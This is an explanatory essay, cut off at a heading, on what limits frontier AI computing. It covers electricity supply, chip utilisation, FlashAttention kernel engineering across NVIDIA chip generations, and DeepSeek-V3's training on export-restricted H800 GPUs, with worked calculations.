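# Software efficiency, kernel engineering and electricity supply as limits on frontier AI computing

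## From electricity to useful computation

The computing available to a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, depends on how much electricity its data centres receive, how much arithmetic its chips do with that electricity, and how well its software uses the chips. According to *AI energy use*, a running survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, the power needed to train a frontier model was doubling every year as of 2025, while the energy efficiency of AI hardware improved by about 40% a year. A developer that needs more computing can build another data centre and find electricity for it, or improve its software to get more from the data centres it already has. Comparing these options requires a common unit, and understanding that unit requires knowing how electricity is turned into a finished model.

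### From the power line to the model

A large language model consists mainly of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it continues a text. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The work is arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, and one addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier run at about $10^{26}$ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, a run of that size would take about 400 million years.

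Most frontier AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many operations at once. They are installed in servers mounted in racks, and networks connect the racks so that very large numbers of GPUs can train one model. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the site's operator also has to pay for cooling.

A model runs on an AI chip through kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel is compute-bound if arithmetic limits its speed, and memory-bound if the processor sits idle while it waits for data from memory, in which case faster arithmetic would not help. Much of the work of writing kernels is reducing these memory transfers. Dao (2025), in *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, reports that on Hopper, an older generation of NVIDIA chips, running a common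 matrix multiplication and the step after it in a single kernel is 7 to 15% faster. In his comparison of programming tools, an automatic compiler that a programmer can learn in hours or days reaches about 90% of the attainable speed on memory-bound kernels and 70 to 80% on compute-bound ones. A language that exposes the chip's full structure reaches 100% but takes weeks or months to learn.

Speed also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits 16. Numbers with fewer bits take less time to move and need simpler circuits to multiply, so a chip can process more of them per second, but each result has more rounding error.

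### Five factors

The whole chain reduces to a product:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{IT power} \times \text{peak FLOP per joule} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{running time} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

IT power is the electrical power that reaches the computing equipment, excluding cooling and conversion losses. A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying IT power by the peak FLOP per joule delivered to that equipment gives its peak speed in FLOP/s, which the chips would reach if their arithmetic units were never idle. Utilisation is the share of this peak used for arithmetic the model needs. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and running time gives the total useful computation in FLOP.

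The usual measure of utilisation is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}}$$

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token: a multiplication and an addition to run the model forwards, and roughly twice as much again to work backwards to the adjustments. Take a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters on every token. It needs $6 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, and a chip with a peak of $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s could in principle process about 4,170 tokens per second. If it manages 1,500, its MFU is 36%.

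The numerator excludes work that keeps the chip busy but is not part of the model's own arithmetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) left out calculations that the chips had to repeat, and counted only the parameters active for each token, since many models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. On that basis it reported 21% in steady running, and 18% including the slow stretches after restarts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a target above 40% and explains why this is hard to reach in large runs. Chips have to exchange results, and the loss from this is 10 to 15% at 64 GPUs. When successive parts of the model are on different chips, some chips are idle at the start and end of each batch, and with four such stages the loss is 15 to 25%. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, assigning machines to a job at random can cause network congestion that slows it by a factor of two or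 three.

The first four factors together give the FLOP that the chips perform for the model. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods and data reduce the training FLOP needed to reach a given capability. If a new recipe needs $10^{25}$ FLOP where the old one needed $3 \times 10^{25}$, the factor is 3. Multiplying the training FLOP by this factor gives effective compute, which puts hardware and software gains on one scale. Effective compute figures need to specify the older recipe used as the baseline, since the factor is relative to it.

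### Where the electricity goes

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that GPUs draw only about 40% of the power in a frontier AI data centre at full load. The estimate multiplies three ratios. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips. Network switches and management machines bring the total for all computing equipment to 1.14 times that of the servers. The whole site draws 1.4 times as much as its computing equipment because of cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs draw. GPUs account for 41% of the total, the rest of the servers for 22%, other computing equipment for 9%, and cooling, lighting and conversion losses for 29% (the rounded figures add up to 101%).

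Ritchie's higher estimate, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, is that GPUs can take 50 to 60% of the energy in the largest cloud companies' data centres. Much of the gap may come from differences in power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of site power to IT power, which varies widely between operators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. With a PUE of 1.2, the GPUs' share in the same multiplication rises to 48%. With 1.09, Google's average for 2025, it reaches 53%.

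In August 2026 NVIDIA published a budget that divides the power differently. Of 100 MW from the grid, 20 MW goes to facility overhead and 10 MW to losses in the racks. Another 10 MW does no useful work because of failures, restarts and pauses to save the model's state, which leaves 60 MW for AI. This last deduction is lost time expressed in megawatts, so multiplying the 60 MW by a utilisation averaged over a whole run, including restarts, counts the same loss twice.

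Some power never reaches a chip because the operator holds it in reserve. A rack must be able to draw its maximum at any moment, but much of the time it draws less. NVIDIA sells software that lets other racks use the difference. In NVIDIA's own tests, the software cut the power reserved for a rack of GB200 chips from 125 kW to 90 kW, enough to fit 39% more racks on the same supply. The tests used inference, which means running finished models for users. NVIDIA notes that a site used mainly for training may have room for fewer racks, since each draws more power on average. In the product of five factors, the gain counts as a rise in peak FLOP per joule, with the joules counted as reserved power.

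PUE measures the efficiency of the building, not whether its chips do useful work, so a site could report an excellent PUE with half its GPUs idle. *From Chips to Grids*, by the think tank interface, points out that European monitoring covers PUE and total electricity use but not how intensively operators use their AI hardware.

### One gigawatt for ninety days

To see how much utilisation matters, suppose a site uses all of its 1 GW of IT power for GB200 systems during 90 days of training.

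The first step is to calculate how many chips one gigawatt can power. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a block of eight racks with 576 GPUs that requires 1.2 MW, including its networking, storage and management machines. One gigawatt can power 833 such blocks, or about 480,000 GPUs at 2.08 kW each. Epoch AI's ratios give almost the same figure, 2.09 kW. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives only 1.87 kW per GPU, even with a share of the cooling included. At that figure, one gigawatt would power at least 11% more chips.

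NVIDIA lists a peak speed of 360 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is $10^{15}$ FLOP) for a rack of 72 GPUs at 16-bit precision. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips numbers known to be zero. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so its peak is half that, 180 petaFLOP/s per rack or 2.5 per GPU. The site's 480,000 GPUs therefore have a combined peak of $480{,}000 \times 2.5 \times 10^{15} = 1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, or 1.2 trillion FLOP per joule of IT energy. Over ninety days (7.776 million seconds), the theoretical maximum is $9.33 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

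| Utilisation | Training FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 35% | $3.27 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 45% | $4.20 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Difference | $0.93 \times 10^{27}$ |

The difference would be enough for about nine runs of the size Ostrovsky gives for a recent frontier model. A developer would not use it all on such runs, since companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run.

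To get the same gain at 35% utilisation, the developer would need 45/35 as much capacity, or 1.286 GW. Raising utilisation from 35% to 45% is therefore equivalent to adding about 290 MW of IT power. That extra capacity would draw 400 MW from the grid at a PUE of 1.4, and would cost about $11 billion to build at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

This comparison depends only on the ratio of the two utilisations, so the choice of chip and number format does not affect it. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Using them on the same chips would double both totals in the table if utilisation stayed the same, but the 290 MW figure would not change. That figure does depend on the starting utilisation, and a rise from 20% to 30% would be worth 500 MW on the same site.

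### Three kinds of software gain

Better kernels and better arrangement of work across chips raise utilisation. A faster kernel helps in proportion to its share of the run, so doubling the speed of one that takes a fifth of the time shortens the run by a tenth. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 40% can give at most 2.5 times as much computation, and in practice less, because chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results. The Beam engineers, at 21%, could have gained at most a factor of 4.8.

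Lower precision affects a different factor, peak FLOP per joule. The gain depends on the circuits the manufacturer put on the chip, as a comparison of GB200 with its successor Vera Rubin shows. The figures below are training rates without sparsity for a rack of 72 GPUs, taken or derived from NVIDIA's published specifications for the two systems.

| Bits per number | GB200, petaFLOP/s | Vera Rubin, petaFLOP/s |
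|---|---|---|
| 16 | 180 | 288 |
| 8 | 360 | 1,260 |
| 4 | 720 | 2,520 |

On GB200, each halving of the number of bits per number doubles the computing rate, but on Vera Rubin the step from 16 to 8 bits more than quadruples it. A developer that stays with 16-bit numbers gets 1.6 times the speed from the new rack, while one that has learned to train in 8 bits gets 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of GB200. The gain comes from both hardware and software, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

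Lower precision raises actual speed by less than it raises the peak. *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on GPUs, including consumer models, found that large models trained about 50% faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, well short of the theoretical maximum. If the peak doubles but speed rises by only 50%, utilisation measured against the new peak falls by a quarter. Comparing published utilisation figures can therefore mislead, because on a GB200 a run at 30% of the 8-bit peak does as much arithmetic as one at 60% of the 16-bit peak.

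Rounding error limits how far precision can be lowered. Training changes each parameter in very small steps. If a step is less than half the gap between neighbouring values the format can represent, rounding to the nearest value puts the parameter back where it was. A 4-bit format can represent only 16 values, so the gaps are wide. If Epoch AI is right that most frontier runs already use 8 bits, developers have made the move from 16 bits to 8, and halving precision again to 4 bits is harder.

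Algorithmic efficiency has no known ceiling, because nobody has established the smallest amount of arithmetic that a given capability requires. Gains come from better data as well as better methods, and an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that data may account for most of the gain, making the common name "algorithmic progress" misleading. Some of the apparent gain also comes from leaving out compute already spent on other models. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but only because the larger model had already been trained. A frontier developer with no stronger model to learn from cannot count on such savings.

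There is also some evidence that algorithmic efficiency depends on the other four factors. The essay cites experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26-fold at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If the pattern holds at larger scales, a developer that runs short of electricity also loses part of its algorithmic gains. However, the experiments stopped around $10^{18}$ FLOP, some eight orders of magnitude below a frontier run, so they are a reason for caution but don't establish that the pattern holds for frontier models.

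People use "software efficiency" for all three kinds of gain, and often for other things too. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* credits software with raising performance per watt by up to five times in a single month, but the figure is for one model, DeepSeek V4, and NVIDIA sells the chips. Epoch AI's newsletter uses the term for a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, which published estimates put at a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, combines hardware, software, networking and operations into a single term, which it multiplies by available power and proposes to track in tokens per joule. Dao separates algorithm and data efficiency from hardware efficiency.

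These differences affect forecasts. For a site with 1 GW of IT power and 40% utilisation, a forecaster who takes software efficiency to mean utilisation will conclude that software can provide a one-time gain equivalent to at most another 1.5 GW. A forecaster who means algorithmic efficiency, and assumes that it triples every year, will expect the same site to do the work of 9 GW after two years and see no reason for the growth to stop there. Even with identical measurements, the two could disagree about whether the developer needs a new power plant.

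## FlashAttention: one operation rewritten for each new chip

FlashAttention is a kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token of a text to the others. Tri Dao, of Princeton University and chief scientist of Together AI, has published four versions with various co-authors since 2022, covering three generations of NVIDIA chips. The papers report both the kernel's speed and the chip's peak speed, so they show how much utilisation depends on one piece of software and how long it takes for a version suited to a new chip to appear.

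For every token, attention uses three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. Softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights adding up to 1, is applied to the scores of each query, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. For a text of $N$ tokens and lists of length $d$, the calculation is

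$$S = QK^{\top}, \qquad P = \text{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ each have $N$ rows and $d$ columns. (Implementations also scale the scores by a constant, which makes no difference here.) A model runs many copies of this calculation side by side, called heads, usually with $d$ equal to 64 or 128. The matrices $S$ and $P$ have $N^2$ entries, so a text twice as long makes them four times as large. At 8,192 tokens and 16-bit precision, each takes 134 MB per head. In a language model a token may only use earlier tokens, a restriction known as the causal mask, and about half the entries are unnecessary.

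### Memory levels and the roofline

A GPU has several levels of memory, and the faster ones are much smaller. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, give these figures for the H100, a chip of NVIDIA's Hopper generation:

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Cache shared by the whole chip | 50 MB | 12 TB/s |
| Shared memory | 228 KB in each of 132 processors | 31 TB/s in total |
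| Registers | 256 KB in each of 132 processors | not given |

Each of the 132 processors also has tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices. Together, the tensor cores peak at 989 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers (a teraFLOP is $10^{12}$ FLOP).

Whether a kernel can approach that peak depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The roofline rule gives the upper limit:

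$$\text{attainable FLOP/s} = \min(\text{peak FLOP/s},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{FLOP per byte})$$

A kernel on the H100 is memory-bound if its intensity is below $989 / 3.35 \approx 295$ FLOP per byte and compute-bound if it is above that.

Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows takes $2 \times 8{,}192^3$ operations and moves three matrices of two-byte numbers, which comes to about 2,700 FLOP per byte, so the tensor cores limit its speed. Softmax does roughly five operations on each score while reading two bytes and writing two. That is only 1.25 FLOP per byte, so memory bandwidth limits it to 4.2 teraFLOP/s, or 0.4% of the peak.

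A plain implementation of attention uses three kernels. The first multiplies $Q$ by $K^{\top}$ and writes $S$ to main memory, the second reads $S$ and writes $P$, and the third reads $P$ and multiplies it by $V$. The two multiplications take $4N^2d$ operations. The kernels transfer a matrix of $N^2$ entries to or from main memory four times, at two bytes per entry, or $8N^2$ bytes in total. The intensity is $d/2$, which is 64 FLOP per byte when $d$ is 128. This limits the H100 to 214 teraFLOP/s, or 22% of its peak, however well engineers write each kernel.

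If $S$ and $P$ never left the chip, only the $8Nd$ bytes of $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ would have to move on or off it. The intensity would then be $N/2$, or about 4,100 FLOP per byte for 8,192 tokens. Real kernels fall short of this because they read some inputs more than once, but the margin above 295 is large.

### Tiling, the running softmax and recomputation

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) designed FlashAttention to keep the two large matrices on the chip while still computing the exact result. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to speed up attention with approximations that skip part of the arithmetic, but many of these were no faster in practice because memory traffic was the limit.

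The first technique is tiling, which means working through the matrices in blocks small enough for shared memory. In the order that later versions use, a processor loads a block of, say, 128 queries, then the first block of 128 keys and values. It computes a 128 × 128 block of scores, which takes 32 KB at 16 bits per score. It turns the scores into weights, adds up the values using those weights, and discards the scores and weights before loading the next block of keys and values. After the last block, it writes the output for its queries to main memory.

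Softmax stands in the way of this, because every weight depends on all the scores in its row:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i - m}}{\sum_j e^{s_j - m}}, \qquad m = \max_j s_j$$

Subtracting the maximum $m$ does not change the result, but it prevents overflow: $e^{100}$ is already too large for an ordinary 32-bit number. A processor that has seen only the first block knows neither the maximum nor the sum of the whole row. The running softmax gets round this by keeping three quantities, the largest score so far ($m$), the sum of exponentials so far ($\ell$) and the unfinished output ($o$). When a new block arrives, it corrects the old quantities for the new maximum:

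$$m' = \max(m, \max_i s_i)$$
$$\ell' = e^{m - m'}\,\ell + \sum_i e^{s_i - m'}$$
$$o' = e^{m - m'}\,o + \sum_i e^{s_i - m'}\,v_i$$

After the last block, the output is $o/\ell$.

Suppose one query has the scores 1, 2, 4 and 3, the corresponding values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the processor takes two at a time. The first block gives

$$m = 2, \quad \ell = e^{-1} + 1 = 1.368, \quad o = 10e^{-1} + 20 = 23.68$$

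The second block contains a larger score, so the maximum rises to 4 and the old results shrink by a factor of $e^{2-4} = 0.135$:

$$\ell' = 0.135 \times 1.368 + 1 + e^{-1} = 1.553$$
$$o' = 0.135 \times 23.68 + 30 + 40e^{-1} = 47.92$$

The output is $47.92/1.553 = 30.86$, exactly what softmax over all four scores at once would give.

During training, the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, needs the weights $P$ again, and a plain implementation keeps them in main memory until then. FlashAttention discards them and recomputes them block by block from $Q$ and $K$, saving only one or two numbers per query to do so. The second version saves one, $L = m + \ln \ell$, and computes each weight as $e^{s_i - L}$. In the example, $L$ is 4.44, so the score of 4 gets a weight of $e^{-0.44} = 0.64$. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its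 square.

Recomputation saves time even though it adds arithmetic. On an A100, the chip before the H100, Dao and colleagues measured the forward and backward passes of attention for a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early language model. Memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though they counted 13% more arithmetic. They also proved that no exact method can do fundamentally better on memory traffic across all sizes of on-chip memory. Once a kernel has cut memory traffic this far, further gains have to come from other improvements.

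### From the A100 to Blackwell

According to *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), the first version still reached only 25 to 40% of the A100's peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, while a well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90%. The second version made better use of the same chip. The A100 reaches only 19.5 teraFLOP/s outside its tensor cores, so each operation there takes 16 times as long. Version 2 therefore leaves the division to the end, as in the formulas above, instead of normalising the output after each block as version 1 did.

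Version 2 also divides the work differently. Version 1 gave each head to one processor, but batches of long texts often have too few heads to occupy all 108 processors of an A100. Version 2 spreads the queries of a single head over several processors. Within a processor, it assigns different queries to each group of threads, so the groups no longer have to combine partial results through shared memory. Attention ran about twice as fast as in version 1, at up to 230 teraFLOP/s, or 73% of the A100's peak.

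On the H100, the same kernel reached 335 teraFLOP/s, about a third of the chip's much higher peak, partly because it used none of the chip's new instructions. These let a program copy data and multiply matrices asynchronously, so it can do other work in the meantime. The exponentials in softmax also slowed the kernel, because a separate unit computes them at only 3.9 trillion per second. When $d$ is 128, attention needs 512 matrix-multiplication operations for each exponential, but this unit does about 256 times fewer operations per second than the tensor cores. The exponentials therefore take half as long as the multiplications, and if the tensor cores have to wait for the exponentials, they are idle for a third of the time.

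Version 3 overlaps the softmax with the matrix multiplications. Some groups of threads only load data while others compute, and two computing groups take turns, so that one does its softmax while the other uses the tensor cores. In one test this alternation raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 teraFLOP/s. With further overlapping, Shah and colleagues reached 740 teraFLOP/s, 75% of the chip's peak. With 8-bit numbers they reached close to 1,200 teraFLOP/s, which is about 60% faster, although the 8-bit format doubles the peak.

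*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) is written for the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip that NVIDIA also uses in its GB200 systems. The paper puts the chip's 16-bit peak at 2,250 teraFLOP/s. In each processor, the tensor cores do twice as many operations per clock cycle as on Hopper, but the exponential unit and the bandwidth of shared memory have stayed the same. For one block of 128 queries and 128 keys, the multiplications and the exponentials now take 1,024 cycles each. In the backward pass, moving data through shared memory takes 3,328 cycles, compared with 2,560 for the multiplications.

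Zadouri and colleagues reduced the load on the exponential unit by computing 10 to 25% of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic circuits. Any exponential can be written as a power of two, and its exponent can be split into a whole and a fractional part: $2^{3.7} = 2^3 \times 2^{0.7}$. Multiplying by $2^3$ only changes a few bits in the stored number. A cubic polynomial approximates $2^{0.7}$ as 1.62454, and the true value is 1.62450. Rounding to 16 bits causes a much larger error.

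The kernel also skips most of the corrections in the running softmax. It keeps the old maximum as its reference unless the new one would require a correction by more than a factor of 256. In the four-number example, it would stay with 2, giving $\ell = 11.48$ and $o = 354.1$, and the output would still be 30.86. According to Dao's slides from August 2025, this skips 90% of the corrections. For the backward pass, the kernel keeps more intermediate results in a new memory next to the tensor cores and lets two processors share a multiplication, so that each loads only half of one input. That cuts the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles, 5% longer than the multiplications take.

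| Version | Chip | 16-bit peak, teraFLOP/s | Best speed, teraFLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 312 | about 125 | 25–40% |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 312 | 230 | 50–73% |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 989 | 740 | up to 75% |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | up to 71% |

The best speed rose about 13-fold between the first row and the last. Faster chips account for a factor of 7.2, and running at a higher share of peak speed accounts for a factor of 1.8. That second gain was complete by version 2. The share of peak has stayed between 71 and 75% since 2023, so the later rewrites have kept it from falling on new chips but have not raised it further.

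Version 4 is no longer the fastest kernel in every case. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft of September 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3% over it on the B200. The new kernel replaces the running maximum with a fixed reference, which removes the repeated corrections. The forward pass is 13% faster without a causal mask. With the mask, as in language models, it is 1.5% slower, though the backward pass is 8% faster. *AVO* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for faster kernels, notes that improving on version 4 takes deep hardware expertise.

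### How long a new chip waits

A new chip can make an old kernel unusable. FlashAttention version 3 does not run on the B200, a Blackwell chip, because Blackwell no longer has the matrix instruction it relied on, according to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used AI programming framework. When Twelve Labs, a company that builds video models, moved to the B300, a later Blackwell chip, it had to fall back from version 3 to version 2. The early release of version 4 did not support the dimensions of its model.

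Falling back to an older version of FlashAttention loses much of a new chip's speed. NVIDIA found that on a B200, with texts of 32,768 tokens, version 4 was 3.6 times as fast as version 2 in the forward pass and 3.15 times as fast in the backward pass. Since version 4 reaches at most about 1,600 teraFLOP/s, version 2 can hardly have exceeded 450, or 20% of the chip's peak. For attention, a B200 running version 2 was therefore slower than the H100 it replaced, which reaches 740 teraFLOP/s with version 3.

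The wait for each kernel can be estimated from the chip's year and the kernel's date. *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (Sul, Lim and colleagues, 2025) dates the A100 to 2020 and the B200 to 2024, and NVIDIA's description of the H100 is from 2022. Because the chips are dated only by year, each estimated wait has a twelve-month range.

| Chip | Tuned kernel | Months after the chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | Version 2, July 2023 | 30–42 |
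| H100 (2022) | Version 3, July 2024 | 18–30 |
| B200 (2024) | Version 4, first code, about July 2025 | 6–18 |
| B200 (2024) | Version 4, paper, March 2026 | 14–26 |

*FlashAttention-4*, the developers' own post on tridao.me, dates the first code to eight months before the post. By September 2025 engineers at the cloud company Modal (2025) were working out how the kernel functioned from its code, since there was no paper yet. They thought its new mathematics mattered less than the complexity of its pipeline, in which many operations run at once and have to wait for one another at the right moments.

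The table probably overstates the delay, since FlashAttention was not the only option. NVIDIA's own kernel library, cuDNN, supported fast attention on Blackwell early, according to PyTorch. In March 2025 Hazy Research (2025), a group at Stanford University, released attention kernels for the B200 that ran at nearly the speed of cuDNN. Simpler operations, such as matrix multiplication without a softmax, can be even quicker to adapt. Together AI claims to have had some of the fastest 8-bit and 4-bit matrix multiplications for Blackwell within a week of getting access to the hardware, though it was adapting an existing toolkit.

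FlashAttention-4's forward pass was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as that of cuDNN 9.13, a 2025 release of NVIDIA's own library. NVIDIA's engineers then adopted many of FlashAttention-4's techniques, and the latest cuDNN is about as fast. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, an unnamed specialist says that NVIDIA has the best kernel engineers in the world and still needed "a long time" to optimise for Blackwell, but he doesn't say how many months.

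Some of the work carries over between chips. Version 4 starts the longest tasks first so that no processor is still running one after the others have finished. On the H200, a Hopper chip, this alone made attention 4 to 14% faster. Better tools may also shorten the next rewrite. Version 4 is written in a language embedded in Python, and its forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for version 3. An engineer can therefore test many more variants in a day.

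The obstacles change from chip to chip, however. The B300 has twice the exponential throughput of the B200, which makes the polynomial less useful. Even chips of the same generation can need different kernels. *MpFA* (2026) notes that attention kernels for consumer Blackwell chips cannot make full use of the data-centre version, which feeds its tensor cores differently. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (September 2026), Together AI's engineers described their first few days with Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, on which they had started again with matrix multiplication.

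### The gain for a whole model

If an operation takes a share $f$ of a model's running time and becomes $s$ times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole:

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Even an infinitely fast kernel cannot bring more than $1/(1-f)$.

The early papers show how much the overall speedup depends on $f$. Dao and colleagues trained the language model BERT on 512-token texts only 15% faster than the previous record. For GPT-2, they reported a threefold speedup over a common implementation, with attention up to 7.6 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, faster attention could explain the whole speedup only if attention had taken 77% of the original time. More likely, the implementation they compared against was slow in other places too.

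Dao's tests of version 2 allow a cleaner estimate of attention's share of training time, because they compare versions 1 and 2 in the same models. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, training speed rose from 189 to 196 teraFLOP/s per GPU (4%) with texts of about 2,000 tokens, and from 170 to 220 (29%) with texts of about 8,000 tokens. If version 2 made attention twice as fast in both cases, attention took about 7% of the training time under version 1 with the shorter texts and 45% with the longer ones.

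Attention's share of the arithmetic depends on the model's width as well as the length of the text. In a standard transformer, the ratio of attention arithmetic to all other arithmetic is roughly $N/(6h)$, where $N$ is the text length in tokens and $h$ is the width, the number of values the model uses to represent each token. At 8,192 tokens, attention accounts for 40% of the arithmetic in a model with a width of 2,048, but only 8% with a width of 16,384. Larger models therefore gain less from a faster attention kernel unless they also train on longer texts.

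This formula counts every score, including those the causal mask removes. Dao followed that convention when he reported an MFU of 72% for a 2.7-billion-parameter model, but acknowledged that one could argue for halving the attention term. Halving it would lower the figure to about 60% without changing the training speed.

The table below applies Amdahl's law to three improvements on the B200. The 3.3 for version 2 combines NVIDIA's figures for the two passes, and the 1.3 for cuDNN is the best case.

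| Change of attention kernel | Attention takes 7% of the time | 20% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 to Stashuk and colleagues' kernel (1.073 times as fast) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| cuDNN 9.13 to version 4 (1.3 times) | 1.6% | 4.8% | 12% |
| Version 2 to version 4 (3.3 times) | 5.1% | 16% | 46% |
| Upper limit for any kernel | 7.5% | 25% | 82% |

If attention takes 20% of the time at the site with 1 GW of IT power, moving from cuDNN 9.13 to FlashAttention-4 would be equivalent to adding at most 48 MW of capacity. Moving from FlashAttention-2 would be equivalent to adding about 160 MW, mostly because it replaces software that is outdated for the new chip, and a developer can make that gain only once per chip generation. Refining a kernel that already suits the chip gains much less, about 14 MW for the most recent improvement. To gain more, engineers also have to speed up other operations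 and reduce the time chips spend waiting for one another, which Sul and colleagues now consider the main bottleneck.

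## DeepSeek-V3: training a large model on restricted chips

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, DeepSeek-V3, on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs. NVIDIA designed the H800 to comply with American export rules. It closely resembles the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, so a central problem of the project was to keep the chips from waiting for data from one another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how DeepSeek dealt with this problem. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adds measurements from the cluster.

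### A slower link between chips

The export rules did not slow the arithmetic that matters for language models. The utilisation figures of Zhao and colleagues imply a 16-bit peak of about 989 teraFLOP/s, the same as the H100's. NVIDIA reduced the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use. It also cut the bandwidth of NVLink, which connects the eight GPUs in a server, from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions. Traffic between servers travels over InfiniBand, a fast type of network, and each GPU has its own network card with 50 GB/s in each direction.

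Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model such as V3. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, the router picks 8 out of 256 experts, and one more expert processes every token. The 256 experts in each of these layers are spread across 64 GPUs in eight servers, so the GPUs have to send every token's data to the right experts and then collect the results.

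*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on V3's successor, gives a rule for when a chip can hide this communication behind its arithmetic:

$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{V_{\text{comp}}}{V_{\text{comm}}}$$

Here $C$ is the chip's speed in FLOP/s, $B$ is the bandwidth of its link, and the two volumes are the amounts of arithmetic and data. One expert does $6hd$ operations on each token, where $h$ is the width of the model and $d$ is the width of the expert. Each token requires $3h$ bytes of data transfer, with one byte per value sent to the expert and two per value returned. The right-hand side is therefore $2d$. V3's experts have a width of 2,048, so they do 4,096 operations per byte transferred.

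At its 8-bit peak, an H100 does about 4,400 operations in the time NVLink moves one byte in one direction, so communication and arithmetic would be almost in balance. An H800 does 9,900, so its NVLink has less than half the bandwidth needed for balance, and InfiniBand is four times slower than that. Real kernels run below peak, which reduces the shortfall somewhat. DeepSeek found that communication and arithmetic took about equally long, so a GPU that did one after the other would have spent about half its time waiting.

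### Sparse experts

DeepSeek accepted this traffic because experts greatly reduce the arithmetic needed. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues put its training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter dense model and 2,448 billion for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.

The engineers also adapted the router to the network by limiting each token to experts in at most four of the eight servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each chosen server, and NVLink then passes it on to the GPUs inside. Without the limit, a token whose eight experts were in eight different servers would cross InfiniBand eight times. The limit also changes the model, because it rules out some combinations of experts. DeepSeek dropped it for V4, whose experts are 50% wider and so do more arithmetic per byte.

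### Eight-bit numbers with many scaling factors

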